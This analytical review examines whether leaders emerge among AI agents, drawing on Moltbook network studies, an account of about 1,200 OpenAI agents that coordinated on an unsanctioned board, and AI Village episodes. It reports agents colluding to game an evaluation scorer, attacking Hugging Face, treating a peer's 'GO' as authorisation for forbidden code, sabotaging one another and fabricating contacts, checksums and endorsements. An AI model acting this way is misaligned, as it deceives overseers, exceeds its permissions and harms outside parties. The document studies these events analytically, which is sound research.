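Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that agents carry out explicit steps and ignore general advice. The evidence on upvoting supports this only weakly. The files had long recommended upvoting good contributions, yet 97.3% of comments had no upvotes. When upvoting became an explicit step in March, the share of comments with an upvote rose only from 4.4% to 4.8%.

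The shared file makes leaders harder to identify, because thousands of agents can change their behaviour on the same day without following one another.

### Activity and attention

Several studies measured inequality on Moltbook with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and close to 1 if one agent has everything. For *n* agents with amounts *x<sub>i</sub>* and mean *x̄*,

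$$G = \frac{1}{2n^2\bar{x}}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}|x_i-x_j|$$

*The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) found a coefficient of 0.839 for the number of posts and comments each agent wrote in the first three and a half days, which is not a measure of influence. Agents seem to have received attention more evenly. The median agent in the reply network received replies from six others but replied to only one, although the mean was 11.7 in both directions.

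*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) shows the same contrast in data from the launch to 8 February. The ten busiest commenters wrote about 40% of all comments, while the ten agents that received the most comments got only about 2%.

Attention was still unequal. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (Hou and Ji, 2026) reports that the top 10% of agents received nearly half of all incoming interactions in a snapshot from 2 February. But that group included about 1,700 agents, so this does not mean that a handful dominated the site.

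Upvotes were far more concentrated among accounts than posts were. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) reports a Gini coefficient of 0.992 for upvotes received in the first 12 days, compared with 0.601 for posts written. The top 1% of accounts received 97% of the upvotes.

These upvote figures are probably too high. One post had 886,840 upvotes in this dataset, but no post had more than 7,858 in Zerhoudi and colleagues' data, which cover the same days. The site may have deleted some posts or corrected faulty counts in the meantime. Excluding 16 accounts lowers Price and colleagues' coefficient to 0.837. Upvotes were still very unequal in Zerhoudi and colleagues' data, where the top 1% of agents received 43.5% of them.

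### Did the same agents stay on top?

Inequality on a given day does not show that any agent leads for long. Suppose ten agents receive 100 replies a day between them, with one agent getting 55 and the other nine getting 5 each. The daily Gini coefficient is 0.45 whether the same agent gets the 55 replies every day or a different one does.

| | Replies to the top agent each day | Total for each agent after ten days | Gini coefficient of the totals |
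|---|---|---|---|
| The same agent is always on top | 55 | 550 for one agent, 50 for each of the others | 0.45 |
| Each agent is on top once | 55 | 100 for every agent | 0 |

Someone who looked at a single day could not tell these cases apart. The first has a lasting leader and the second has none.

Li, Li and Zhou tested whether Moltbook had lasting leaders by computing each agent's PageRank score for each day from that day's comments and replies. They ranked the agents by score, found the largest gap between neighbouring scores, and called every agent above the gap a supernode. Each day had fewer than ten supernodes, and these were different agents on different days. They conclude that Moltbook did not develop a lasting core of influential agents.

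This turnover is compatible with the strong concentration in the other studies, but the evidence for it has weaknesses. Li, Li and Zhou don't give a rate of turnover, and their method can exaggerate it. Suppose the highest scores are 10, 9 and 3 on Monday and 10, 7 and 6.5 on Tuesday, with the remaining scores close behind the third. The agent in second place counts as a supernode only on Monday, even though its rank is the same on both days.

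They also found that the share of PageRank held by the top agents fell sharply after the first few days. Much of that drop was inevitable because the network grew from only 19 agents on 28 January to more than 23,000 a week later. With 19 agents, the top ten necessarily held more than half of the total.

An agent called eudaemon_0 ranked first in two datasets covering the same period. It received the most comments in Li, Li and Zhou's data, though its lead was modest, with 4,462 comments against 3,586 for the next agent. It also had the highest PageRank in Price and colleagues' data, which contain only about a tenth as many comments. In that smaller dataset, 423 agents, or about 3% of the network, had commented on its posts, but this may be an undercount because the site supplied at most 100 comments per post. These totals do not show whether the attention came steadily or in a single burst.

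Other rankings agree less well. Dominus and SelfOrigin ranked third and seventh in a PageRank list from a different team, Li and colleagues, but neither is among the ten most commented-on agents in the data that run four days longer. They may have lost their position, or the lists may differ because one uses PageRank and the other counts comments.

Agents may also have dropped out of the top ranks because they left, rather than because others stopped paying attention to them while they were still active. Of the agents with at least five actions, 92.7% had become inactive more than two days before Zerhoudi and colleagues' 40-day observation period ended. In Price and colleagues' smaller dataset, the median time between an account's first and last recorded action was 2.48 minutes.

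There is some evidence that early arrivals had an advantage. The quarter of agents that posted first had a median of 21 upvotes, and the last quarter had a median of 1. This would fit preferential attachment, but Price and colleagues point out that early agents had more time to collect votes and may have had more skilled owners or help from the site.

*MoltGraph* (2026) comes closest to finding leaders. It reports that a small group of agents repeatedly anchored discussions and returned to the same targets. In one submolt, crab-rave, 97.32% of the comments by each of three agents were followed by another agent's comment on the same post. The paper interprets the three agents' comments as triggers for other agents' behaviour. But a busy discussion would probably have continued without them, and the identical percentages suggest that the three were commenting on the same posts.

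Price and colleagues report that Crab-rave was also largely cut off from other communities. Agents could lead a community like this for weeks without ranking highly on the site as a whole, so the absence of a lasting core across Moltbook doesn't rule out local leaders.

### Did agents use what they read?

Even an agent that stayed on top would not be an authority unless others used what it wrote. Li, Li and Zhou tested whether commenting on a post changed what an agent wrote afterwards. They turned each post into a vector representing its meaning and compared the post an agent had commented on, *v*<sup>*</sup>, with the posts the agent wrote before and after commenting, usually 20 of each:

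$$\Delta = S(W_{\text{after}}, v^*) - S(W_{\text{before}}, v^*)$$

Here *S* is the average similarity between a set of posts *W* and *v*<sup>*</sup>. A positive Δ means the agent moved closer to what it had read. The Δ values centred on zero and looked much the same for random posts from the same day.

Votes did not seem to change what agents wrote either. Li, Li and Zhou divided each agent's posts into consecutive groups of about ten, and checked whether each new group became more like the agent's most popular earlier posts and less like its least popular ones. They found no such shift, and the results were similar when they shuffled the votes at random.

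These are the most direct tests of uptake on Moltbook, but they could easily miss a few influential agents. They average over all the posts that agents commented on, so if only one author in a hundred influenced its readers, the average would barely change. They also measure what agents wrote about, but uptake may involve other actions. An agent that read a warning about a software tool and uninstalled the tool might go on posting about philosophy. A full comparison also needs 40 posts by the same agent, but two thirds of the posting accounts in Price and colleagues' data had posted only once.

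Li, Li and Zhou also published 45 posts asking agents to name influential users or notable posts. Only 15 received comments, and only one drew valid recommendations, which disagreed with each other. This suggests there were no widely recognised leaders. But the 30 unanswered posts are weak evidence, because about 60% of all posts in Zerhoudi and colleagues' data received no comments.

Many comments showed little sign that the agent had considered the post. Zerhoudi and colleagues used a language model trained to recognise arguments and found that 64.6% of the pairs it examined had no argumentative connection.

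Some content did spread widely. In Holtz's data, 34.1% of messages were exact duplicates, and seven templates made up 16.1% of all messages. If agents had been adopting each other's ideas, we would also expect many paraphrases, but messages that weren't exact copies rarely resembled each other. The duplicates probably came more from automated spam than from persuasion.

A possible exception is Crustafarianism, a religion devoted to lobsters. Afisha Daily's *Появилась соцсеть для ИИ-агентов*, a Russian news article, reports one user's claim that his agent invented the religion while he slept. The religion's website listed 64 "prophets", each of whom could add lines to its scripture. If other agents joined on their own initiative, one agent's idea attracted a considerable following, but the list does not show whether the agents or their owners decided to join.

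### What else could explain the results?

Owners could steer their agents, so an apparent leader might have been a person running a campaign. TechRadar cites a CNBC report that posts appeared to result from explicit human direction. Hou and Ji also describe Moltbook as a hybrid of humans and AI. A leader could also disappear because its owner lost interest.

Duplicate accounts could also inflate one another's votes and replies without any independent agent following them. The security researcher Gal Nagli said he had registered 500,000 accounts using a single agent, according to Afisha Daily.

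It is unclear how common duplicates were among active agents. Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that there were no bot farms, because 99.99% of the X accounts in their data had only one agent each. *MoltGraph* found 2,328 agents under the X account of Moltbook's founder, Matt Schlicht, many of them for maintenance and testing, but at most four under any other account. However, one person can open many X accounts, and 71.1% of the accounts in Zerhoudi and colleagues' data had a default picture and no biography.

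An impostor could also have written some of a leading agent's posts. In the first days after the launch, a misconfigured database let anyone take an agent's access key and post under its name, TechRadar reports. Moltbook later reset all the keys, but most of the studies of leadership rely on data from those first days.

Researchers also don't know which models most agents used. Only 1.5% of agents named one in their profile, and 89% of those named Claude. Agents that wrote similar things may simply have been running the same model.

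Karma, the site's reputation score, does not show whether lasting leaders arose. In *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis*, Ting, Minetaki and colleagues (2026) found a correlation of 0.43 between karma and followers, which they interpret as agents choosing to follow others with a good record. But followers could also have produced the karma by upvoting. In the much larger dataset of Zerhoudi and colleagues, the correlation was only 0.001, and the agent with the most karma, about 235,000 points, had written just four posts. They conclude that the site's highest karma scores did not come from participation.

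### Leadership after Meta's purchase

The finding of no lasting core is based on 12 days of data, which is too short a period to show whether leaders emerged later. Research on the following months suggests that Moltbook stayed active and unequal. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (2026), which covers 78 days, shows no visible break in the volume of posts or comments around the purchase. Ting and colleagues, writing after the purchase, found that eigenvector centrality, a measure similar to PageRank, was highly skewed. Their sample had only 3,050 posts, and they analysed it as a single network.

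The largest study is *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026). Its October version covers more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments. Popularity was still heavy-tailed, meaning that a few items or agents were far more popular than the rest. This pattern could arise whether the most popular agents stay the same or change every day.

Researchers could distinguish the two by comparing the ten most commented-on agents each month. With 10,000 active agents, two random lists of ten would share only 0.01 agents on average, so if even two of the ten stayed on the list for several months, that would be strong evidence of lasting prominence. Researchers should also separate agents that lost their place from agents that stopped posting.

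## How did coordinators emerge among OpenAI's agents in July 2026?

In July 2026, about 1,200 agents at OpenAI communicated on a shared message board, though OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. They had a problem in common, unlike Moltbook's agents, which had names and public histories but little shared work. Within a day, some of the OpenAI agents were directing others. About 700 of the 1,200 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

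In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed how the agents worked together. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from advanced AI. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board.

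The agents were taking ExploitGym, a difficult cybersecurity test. Each had its own task and a budget that limited how long it could run, and nobody had put any of them in charge of the others. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so most participants shared the goal of finding a way to pass tasks that they could not pass as intended.

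### The founder hands over its notes

The agent that started the board called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task. It had concluded that the task was impossible, and at about 23:00 UTC on 8 July it posted a request for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

About ten hours after the first message, another agent arrived with the same task and a much larger remaining budget. It called itself PHASEONE[big], where the brackets replace text that OpenAI redacted. It asked for the founder's notes, and the founder sent a file of its findings, reasoning that the newcomer "can take over research". After reading that the founder had already inspected one piece of code, PHASEONE[big] decided not to check it again. The two agents probably ran the same model, so a second inspection might have repeated any mistake in the first.

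The founder had no power to appoint a successor, and nobody had told the other agents to obey one. PHASEONE[big] began dividing up the work anyway, reasoning that there were "too many duplicate efforts" and that it should not "own everything". It sent 31 assignments to other agents within about five hours of arriving.

SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* gives one agent's eventual total as 196 assignments. Wijk and colleagues estimate that this was about 10% of all assignments on the board while the agent was active, with its share falling from about 20% on 9 July to about 5% by 11 July. They consider these percentages uncertain because they identified the agent's assignments and the rest by different methods.

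In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to PHASEONE[big], either directly or through agents that had passed on part of their own assignments. Because the sample is small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 48%. If it was 30%, as in the sample, about 360 of the 1,200 agents received such work. PHASEONE[big] could not have reached that many directly with 196 assignments, unless some went to several agents at once. The investigators don't report how many recipients did the work.

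PHASEONE[big] coordinated projects that other agents had already proposed. An agent called 49903 had suggested a way to learn how the test scored answers, but interest had largely died out after a few early attempts. PHASEONE[big] read the reports of those attempts and put a series of agents in charge of continuing them. These agents recruited volunteers whose budgets were nearly spent, and about a dozen other agents offered to help the most promising volunteer.

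PHASEONE[big] was an unusually active coordinator, but many other agents together made about nine in ten assignments. PHASEONE[big] also asked two agents to audit its own work. So it seems too strong for Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) to call it the "new boss" in a "sprawling hierarchy".

### A coordinator that rose through a discovery

On the afternoon of 11 July, JAN183411 made the technical breakthrough that agents attacking Hugging Face had been working towards. It soon became a coordinator, assigning other agents to particular parts of the attack. When it asked the group to hold while it prepared its next step, another agent reasoned, "Need respect JAN hold", and planned to wait for permission.

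One visible success is some evidence of competence, though limited. JAN183411 was also probably in the best position to know which actions would interfere with its next step, so an agent could respect the hold without trusting JAN183411's judgment on anything else.

Success did not always bring a leading role. An agent called 38148c had made two earlier discoveries that the attack depended on. After the second, another agent, MARB051, alerted the others and created a place on the board to organise the work. Wijk and colleagues describe 38148c mainly as a discoverer, but they name only a few of the eleven agents they count as the attack's most important coordinators, so 38148c may be among the unnamed ones.

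PHASEONE[big] had been prominent earlier, but it was not a main coordinator of the group's new project, the attack. It sent some assignments, hoping the attack would help its own project, but the agents it assigned found no connection between the two, and it seemed to lose interest.

### Owners, holds and vetoes

Hundreds of agents used the same files and tools, so one could easily ruin another's work. The agents developed several conventions to prevent this. An "owner" was responsible for a shared resource or project. Agents sent a HOLD message to ask others not to act, a VETO to reject a proposed action, and a GO to give permission to proceed.

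Coordination messages, including holds, plans and assignments, were a small part of the board's traffic. Wijk and colleagues counted 3,810 of them between 7 and 13 July, compared with 19,261 questions or requests and 37,386 messages that shared information or ideas.

One team used the conventions carefully when a shared file disappeared and its owner, agent B, did not respond. Agent D had its own copy and tested it. It hesitated to upload the copy because only the owner was supposed to, and weighed whether breaking that rule was worse than leaving the file missing. D then looked for a precedent and found that agent C had once waited before stepping in during an emergency. D announced a countdown and uploaded the copy when no one vetoed it. When B returned, it thanked D for taking over and said it would hold off on making changes itself.

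In another case, an agent proposed a riskier action and said it would go ahead unless somebody vetoed it. It waited about 40 seconds, got no reply and proceeded. Silence over such a short window is little evidence of agreement, because an agent that read the board once every ten minutes would have only about a 7% chance of looking during that window, and would then need time to object.

An agent could veto a proposal without holding a high position. One agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to request access and asked the group to consent or veto. Agent 38148c vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the first agent dropped the idea.

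The conventions sometimes failed. One agent found that somebody had changed its files despite its HOLD, and OpenAI quotes another complaining that a peer "ignored our pause requests". Agents could also mistake the absence of an objection for permission. One that had obtained access to a cloud service reasoned that it was free to explore because the board had no hold against doing so, although the service's owner had not given permission.

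A convention could emerge without a single leader introducing it. On 9 July, an agent created a mailbox where others could leave it messages, but nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent apparently had the same idea independently because the main list had become too long. Its mailbox received a few messages. Later that day, another agent saw someone else's new mailbox and copied the idea within minutes. That copy eventually held 124 entries. Since the first inventor had no followers, the idea seems to have spread because it solved a growing problem.

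### Why did agents comply?

Most agents that joined the attack did not give an assignment as a reason. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the reasons that 100 agents expressed when they joined during the busiest period. Each agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to tasks, or records of other attempts | 89 |
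| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program that the task was about | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

At least three quarters of these agents therefore seem to have joined for reasons that did not include an instruction. They may still have relied on informational authority by accepting the claim that the attack was worthwhile. The investigators did not check these classifications carefully, and an agent's stated reasons may be incomplete.

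Instructions did sometimes change agents' behaviour. OpenAI describes an agent that stopped before running unauthorised code because it recognised that its task did not allow this. Another agent then posted a GO with a six-minute deadline. The first agent welcomed the "authorization" and continued, even though its peer had no right to authorise anything. This is unusually clear evidence of directive authority, because the agent had just identified a reason not to act. The deadline may also have contributed, since it left the agent less time to reconsider.

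Some agents refused to take part, including one that saw what others were doing and called it "clearly unethical". But of 533 agents that had used the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined in.

Agents also complied because they believed they had little to lose. Many thought the scorer would disqualify them for something they had already done, and coordinators asked these agents to try experiments that could end their own runs. One agent, KAM1196A, initially promised to help and reasoned, "We should obey collective." It later tried to delay by two hours, and another agent pressed it to keep its promise, arguing that it had no score left to lose and could "save hundreds". KAM1196A appears to have agreed, but the investigators are not certain that it carried out the experiment.

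EARLY[big] was reluctant to sacrifice its run because it had a very large budget left. Other agents urged it to do so immediately, and it eventually concluded that its own chance of success was already near zero. That conclusion rested on a belief, shared across the board, that OpenAI's scorer would make a check the agents feared. It did not, so agents that volunteered gave up more than they realised.

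### Claims that other agents rejected

Agents did not accept every confident claim. On 9 July, OUR057A predicted when the next wave of container resets would interrupt the agents' work and told a team to prepare for it. The prediction was wrong, and other agents quickly refuted it. An early theory that a lack of memory caused the resets lost support after agents reported resets that had happened when there was enough memory.

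The agents could also learn from a failed instruction. One agent urged another, 53927, to try to force a reset. 53927 announced the experiment and then went silent. Within ten minutes, others had concluded that the loss was permanent and warned everyone not to repeat the experiment.

But an agent could win support for a weak forecast before anyone knew the outcome. ARC23991NEW saw two waves of resets and predicted another after a similar interval. It persuaded several agents to speed up their plans, but no reset came at the predicted time. The group also never corrected its belief about the scorer, perhaps because an agent could test it only by submitting an answer, which ended the agent's run.

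### Proving who gave an instruction

Any agent could post under any name, so a hold or a GO might not come from its apparent author. Early on 13 July, one agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another and triggered an unwanted action. In August, Nextgov's *OpenAI agents rebuilt internal message board in lead-up to Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that agents had considered signing their messages because they suspected an impostor. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents later did sign them.

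The scheme used digital signatures. An agent created a pair of keys, kept the private one and posted the public one next to its name. It used the private key to compute a signature from the text of each message. Anyone with the public key could check that the holder of the private key had signed exactly that text.

CDA23, an important coordinator on 13 July, posted the first known key and announced that future GO messages would need a signature. By the end of that day, at least 19 agents had posted keys, all within about two and a half hours, and together they had signed 429 messages. CDA23 signed 90 of these.

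A valid signature linked a message to earlier messages signed with the same key. It could not prove that the agent was entitled to its name when it first posted the key, because there was no earlier proof of identity. It also did not show that an instruction was sensible or that its author had the right to give it.

Some agents checked signatures properly. One verified CDA23's first signed message and two later ones, then told the board it had done so. Another considered whether to verify a signature that appeared to come from FRESHX, but it seems to have skipped the check, run the script and reported that it had acted on "SIGNED" authorization. The apparent signature worked like a title in a prompt, as a sign of authority that the agent accepted without evidence.

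### After the main coordinators stopped

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including JAN183411, stopped running at the same time. All eleven of the attack's most important coordinators had stopped by early that morning. Wijk and colleagues think an external process probably ended the runs, since the agents had not expected to stop.

Activity on the board then fell sharply. Many ordinary agents had stopped too, and the attack had produced little of use for the agents' original goal. Either could have reduced activity even if the coordinators had kept running, so the drop doesn't show that the group depended on them.

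Coordination continued after the loss. CDA23 was directing other agents the next day, and some of those still running kept reporting to the board when their access stopped working. Agents that rediscovered the board after 13 July also adopted the earlier agents' signing scheme. The coordinators lasted a few days at most, but later agents could use the messages and conventions left on the board.

### Which explanation fits best?

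A longer expected life helped PHASEONE[big], since the founder mentioned its large budget as a reason to hand it the research. JAN183411 also had a large budget, so longevity could have contributed to the rise of both. OpenAI found in its technical report that agents allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join the board. But a large budget was not enough to make an agent a leader. EARLY[big] had one too, and other agents asked it to end its run.

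The founder's notes saved PHASEONE[big] time and showed it which questions were still open. Other agents may have had the same information, because the founder sent the notes through the shared board. How PHASEONE[big] used them may have mattered more. Most agents shared information, whereas PHASEONE[big] repeatedly turned it into tasks for particular agents.

Agents could also use the board to influence each other without issuing orders. Wijk and colleagues rated messages by how much they changed what their readers did, and the highest-rated post was a bundle of code. In a separate project, at least three agents seem to have developed a technique before GSTX[big] did, but GSTX[big]'s version spread. The investigators suggest this may be because GSTX[big] had posted a ready-to-use package.

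A shared goal made assignments easier to accept, because work that helped the coordinator might also help the recipient. The shared goal also makes the coordinator's authority harder to measure, since carrying out an assignment is weak evidence of obedience if the agent would have chosen the same work anyway.

About 95% of the agents involved ran the same internal model, and nearly all the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents often understood messages that seem to omit essential context, and the investigators suggest this may be because the agents shared a model and had similar tasks. The newsletter Understanding AI warns that groups made up mostly of clones, like this one, may be prone to groupthink. The investigators had 122 transcripts from GPT-5.6 Sol agents, which might be enough for a rough comparison of how often each model accepted assignments, but they did not report one.

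Training could explain why the agents accepted instructions from peers. OpenAI trains its leading models to delegate work to other agents through an official collaboration tool. It found that, in rare cases, models had also learned to use improvised channels when the tool was switched off, and that training had reinforced this. OpenAI believes the behaviour generalised from the official tool. Understanding AI reports that Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, said the company sometimes trains models alongside other agents and encourages them to achieve objectives together.

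If this is right, the agents had learned that messages from peers were usually worth acting on, and then acted on them even where nobody had approved the collaboration. OpenAI now plans to train models to distrust unauthorised instructions. However, training to collaborate affected the whole group, so it can't explain why PHASEONE[big] became a coordinator and most other agents didn't.

It seems most likely that training and a shared goal made agents willing to cooperate, while a large budget, inherited notes or a discovery helped particular agents take the lead. Nobody can say how much each factor contributed, because PHASEONE[big] had both the notes and the budget, and there was no similar board without PHASEONE[big] for comparison. The transcripts also cover only agents that interacted with the board, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI launched, so the high participation rate is weak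 evidence of how agents that never found the board would have behaved.

A controlled experiment on a harmless task could separate some of these causes. Researchers could add one newcomer to each of many identical groups, varying whether the newcomer had a large budget and whether it received the founder's notes. They could then repeat the experiment with groups that mix different models, or with models that were not trained to collaborate.

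The existing account also relies heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which Wijk and colleagues used to analyse the transcripts and identify the eleven main coordinators. It produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. They checked what they could and found errors, but acknowledged that they had to defer substantially to the model. GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the incident, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. Wijk and colleagues therefore warn that its summaries may exaggerate how well the agents coordinated.

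## Do an appointed role or a shared history give an agent authority over others?

Nobody had appointed PHASEONE[big], and it had worked with the agents it directed for only a few hours. Developers usually name one agent the manager, or keep the same agents together for months with memory files and a shared chat. Appointing an agent can be enough to get others to follow its instructions, although the instructions may not help. The effect of a shared history is harder to judge, because groups that have one also differ from other groups in their tasks, models and prompts.

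### A manager that can reject work

In *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams*, two teams each wrote a business report on each of 43 gaming laptops. Each team had a researcher, an analyst, a writer, a critic and a manager, and worked from the laptop's specifications and customer reviews. One team's manager could send work back, while the other's could only comment. Models from five developers were assigned to the roles at random, and both teams for a given laptop used the same assignment.

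The writers faced no penalty for ignoring the manager, but they complied anyway, at least on the surface. Only one of the 34 revised drafts was identical to the draft before it. The typical revision kept 88% of the earlier text and mainly changed its tone. Second drafts had about two more hedging words (such as "may" and "could") per 1,000 words than first drafts, which had been no more hedged than the other team's reports.

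Five language models then scored every report out of five. Utility, which combined practical advice, diagnosis of causes and strategic depth, averaged 4.72 when the manager could only comment and 4.62 when it could reject work (p = 0.009). All five judges favoured the team whose manager could only comment. That team's reports also scored higher for clarity, but the difference was no longer statistically significant if any one of three particular judges was left out. The team whose manager could reject work used 51.5% more tokens.

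It is unclear whether people would notice the difference. Two human raters compared the reports on 20 laptops. In 21 of 39 choices, close to an even split, they preferred the reports from the team without the power to reject.

The harm seems to come from the manager sending work back, rather than from having the power to do so. In the 11 runs where the manager never sent anything back, the reports scored at least as well as the other team's. However, the manager chose when to intervene, so those runs may have been going well from the start.

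The writers may have obeyed without being persuaded, keeping their analysis but softening it enough to satisfy the manager. But a writer might also add "may" because the manager had correctly pointed out that three customer reviews don't prove a design fault. Counting hedging words can't distinguish these cases.

In the experiment, the manager that could reject work also gave orders that named what the worker had to fix. It read the team's whole shared record after every step, while the other manager read only the latest output. Some of the effect may therefore come from more criticism, or more specific criticism, rather than from the manager's authority.

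According to the paper's abstract, authority improves quality when the manager can verify the work, but the experiment doesn't show this. A program checked the technical specifications in the reports and found no errors in 85 of the 86. The manager had almost no factual errors of this kind to correct, so the experiment could not test whether the power to reject helps correct them.

### A chief executive for up to 80 agents

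Anthropic tested appointed roles on a larger scale in its game-building experiment. Groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to create a text-based fantasy game for people to play in a web browser. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and the group shared a forum and a code repository. A baseline prompt told the agents to form teams. A second prompt specified which teams to form, such as programmers, artistic directors and play testers. A third named one agent as chief executive and told the others to take assignments from it.

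The prompts made little difference. All three versions produced bad games that did not run at human speed and had confusing interfaces. The model mattered more for how the agents worked together. With 80 agents, groups running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code but merged few of them, while newer models merged most of theirs. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview did so largely by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 both merged a high share of its changes and did substantial work on shared files.

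These results don't show whether the agents obeyed the chief executive. Anthropic averaged its figures for merging and code sharing over the three prompts, and it did not report how many assignments the chief executive gave or how many the other agents carried out. They might have ignored the chief executive, or they might have followed every instruction and still produced a bad game because the chief executive was no better than they were at judging what people enjoy.

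A chief executive may also have too little time to lead a large group. With twelve hours to divide among 79 subordinates, it would have about nine minutes to read each agent's work, decide what should happen next and write the assignment. Most agents would then spend most of the day deciding for themselves what to do.

The baseline may also have had leaders. Agents that have to form teams can choose someone to divide up the work, as the agents on OpenAI's message board did without being prompted to. If that happened in the baseline, the title would only change which agent leads.

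A title gives an agent no control over the work. If two agents have rewritten the same function in incompatible ways, someone still has to reconcile the code. Titles had more influence in the short debates and medical cases, where agents had to choose between opinions and could not run a test to see who was right.

In another of Anthropic's experiments, some agents gained authority through a procedure. Three agents were told to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. They often sabotaged one another, but in several runs with Mythos 5 they agreed to hold a performance contest. The losers then handed the program over to the agent using Rust, even though this meant abandoning their own users' instructions. The contest wasn't entirely neutral, because the Rust agent had looked for a measure that seemed fair but would probably favour Rust.

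### Leaders in the AI Village

The AI Village has run for more than a year, so it is a good place to look for the effects of a shared history. But its organisers change the goals, models and rules as they go, so its episodes show what can happen, not how often. Much of the daily record also comes from summaries that Claude models wrote, and these summaries carry a warning that they may contain errors.

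The clearest case of appointment came in June 2026, after the organisers had asked several agents to train a leader for themselves. The new leader was a version of Kimi K2.6 trained on 22 examples, which the agents had produced by prompting the Village's existing Kimi K2.6 to act like the leader they wanted (Tekofsky, *AIs finetune their own leader*, 2026). The organisers then put the new leader in a chat room with four other agents and, in their opening message, told the four to follow its instructions (AI Digest, *Follow your leader!*, 2026).

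The leader proposed a dashboard of activity in the Village and gave each agent a part to build. Within forty minutes, three agents had working parts, and over five days the group produced more than 50 sets of code changes. The agents used the leader's instructions. They could have voted to replace it, but nobody called a vote, according to the leader's own memory file in AI Digest's *Fine-Tuned Leader* (2026). The organisers retired the leader on 8 June (AI Digest, 2026).

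The absence of a vote is weak evidence that the agents were satisfied. Replacing the leader required all four followers to agree. If each had independently had a 60% chance of wanting a change, all four would have wanted one only 13% of the time. Tekofsky suggests that the agents kept the leader because its orders never to pause left them no time to reflect on its quality, and because they tended towards consensus. The organisers had also told everyone to follow the leader, so the agents may mainly have been obeying the organisers.

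The followers differed in how closely they obeyed the leader. According to AI Digest, Claude Opus 4.8 kept pausing despite the leader's orders, whereas Gemini 3.5 Flash spent several turns after each task searching the chat history for its next assignment. When the leader temporarily ran out of credits, the others reviewed one another's work until the leader returned.

In January 2026, the agents had chosen a leader by vote. AI Digest's *Elect a village leader. They choose this week’s goal!* reports that three candidates tied with nine approvals each before DeepSeek-V3.2 won a runoff by seven votes to one. The agents then built the interactive fiction game that DeepSeek chose. Four days later they re-elected it by nine votes to none and started its next project, a knowledge base. The organisers had decided in advance that the winner would choose the goal, so they had assigned this authority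 too, although the agents decided who received it.

The agents could follow DeepSeek's plans without believing everything it said. According to a later profile in AI Digest's *DeepSeek News Wire* (2026), other agents' audits usually exposed its errors. DeepSeek would then have had directive authority but limited informational authority.

In an earlier case, OpenAI's o3 took charge without being appointed or elected while the agents were organising a public event in 2025. People in the chat urged the agents to hold a vote. Tekofsky, in *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, reports that Claude Sonnet 3.7 voted for o3, Claude Opus 4 voted against it, and Gemini 2.5 Pro missed the vote because it was busy on its computer. o3 concluded that it should stay by default. When users then encouraged a public vote, o3 announced a result in its own favour without checking the numbers. Sonnet 3.7 did check, even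 though it had voted for o3 earlier, and found that nine of the 13 votes were against o3. o3 then stepped down.

### Claims that lasted for days

During the same project, o3 invented a mailing list of 93 people. It told Sonnet 3.7 to look it up, and Sonnet created an empty file with the list's name. All four agents then spent four days trying to recover the contacts, according to AI Village's *The Story of the World’s First AI-Organized Event*. Opus 4 tried to rebuild the list from its mailbox and ended up with the addresses of the other agents and the help desk.

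People repeatedly told the agents that the list had never existed. One of the organisers wrote that an agent had probably hallucinated it and that all of the agents had then recorded it in their memories. AI Digest says o3 also reported checksums (short codes computed from a file's contents) for files that weren't there.

Kozobarich describes what appears to be the same incident. The agents had logs of themselves searching for the list and discussing it, and they treated these logs as evidence against the people who said it did not exist. But a long search that fails to find a list is evidence that it does not exist. Suppose the agents had started with even odds that the list existed, and a thorough search would find a real list 80% of the time. After one failed search, the odds should have been 5 to 1 against its existence.

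The agents also had less support for the claim than it seemed, because the four memory entries that mentioned the list all traced back to o3. An agent running Opus 4.5 later wrote a history of the Village that presented the incident as the moment when the group trusted its "collective experience over official pronouncements".

A second claim spread in October 2025, when the agents were promoting a tool for checking which benefits people are eligible for. The charity Heifer International turned them down in separate replies to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Tekofsky reports that Sonnet told the others the charity had declined but had also "validated" the tool, and called this "social proof". Opus had understood its own rejection correctly. Its memory file contained both that rejection and Sonnet's claim, but it still wrote emails saying that Heifer had validated the tool and was deploying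 it globally.

This looks like complete deference, because Opus had direct evidence that Sonnet was wrong. But the claim was also useful to an agent trying to persuade other charities. In a later project, the same group of Claude agents invented users and testimonials to promote a puzzle game, although no false claim from another agent had prompted them. They would therefore probably have exaggerated the benefits tool's success even without Sonnet's message. The message may mainly explain why so many of the exaggerations were about the same charity.

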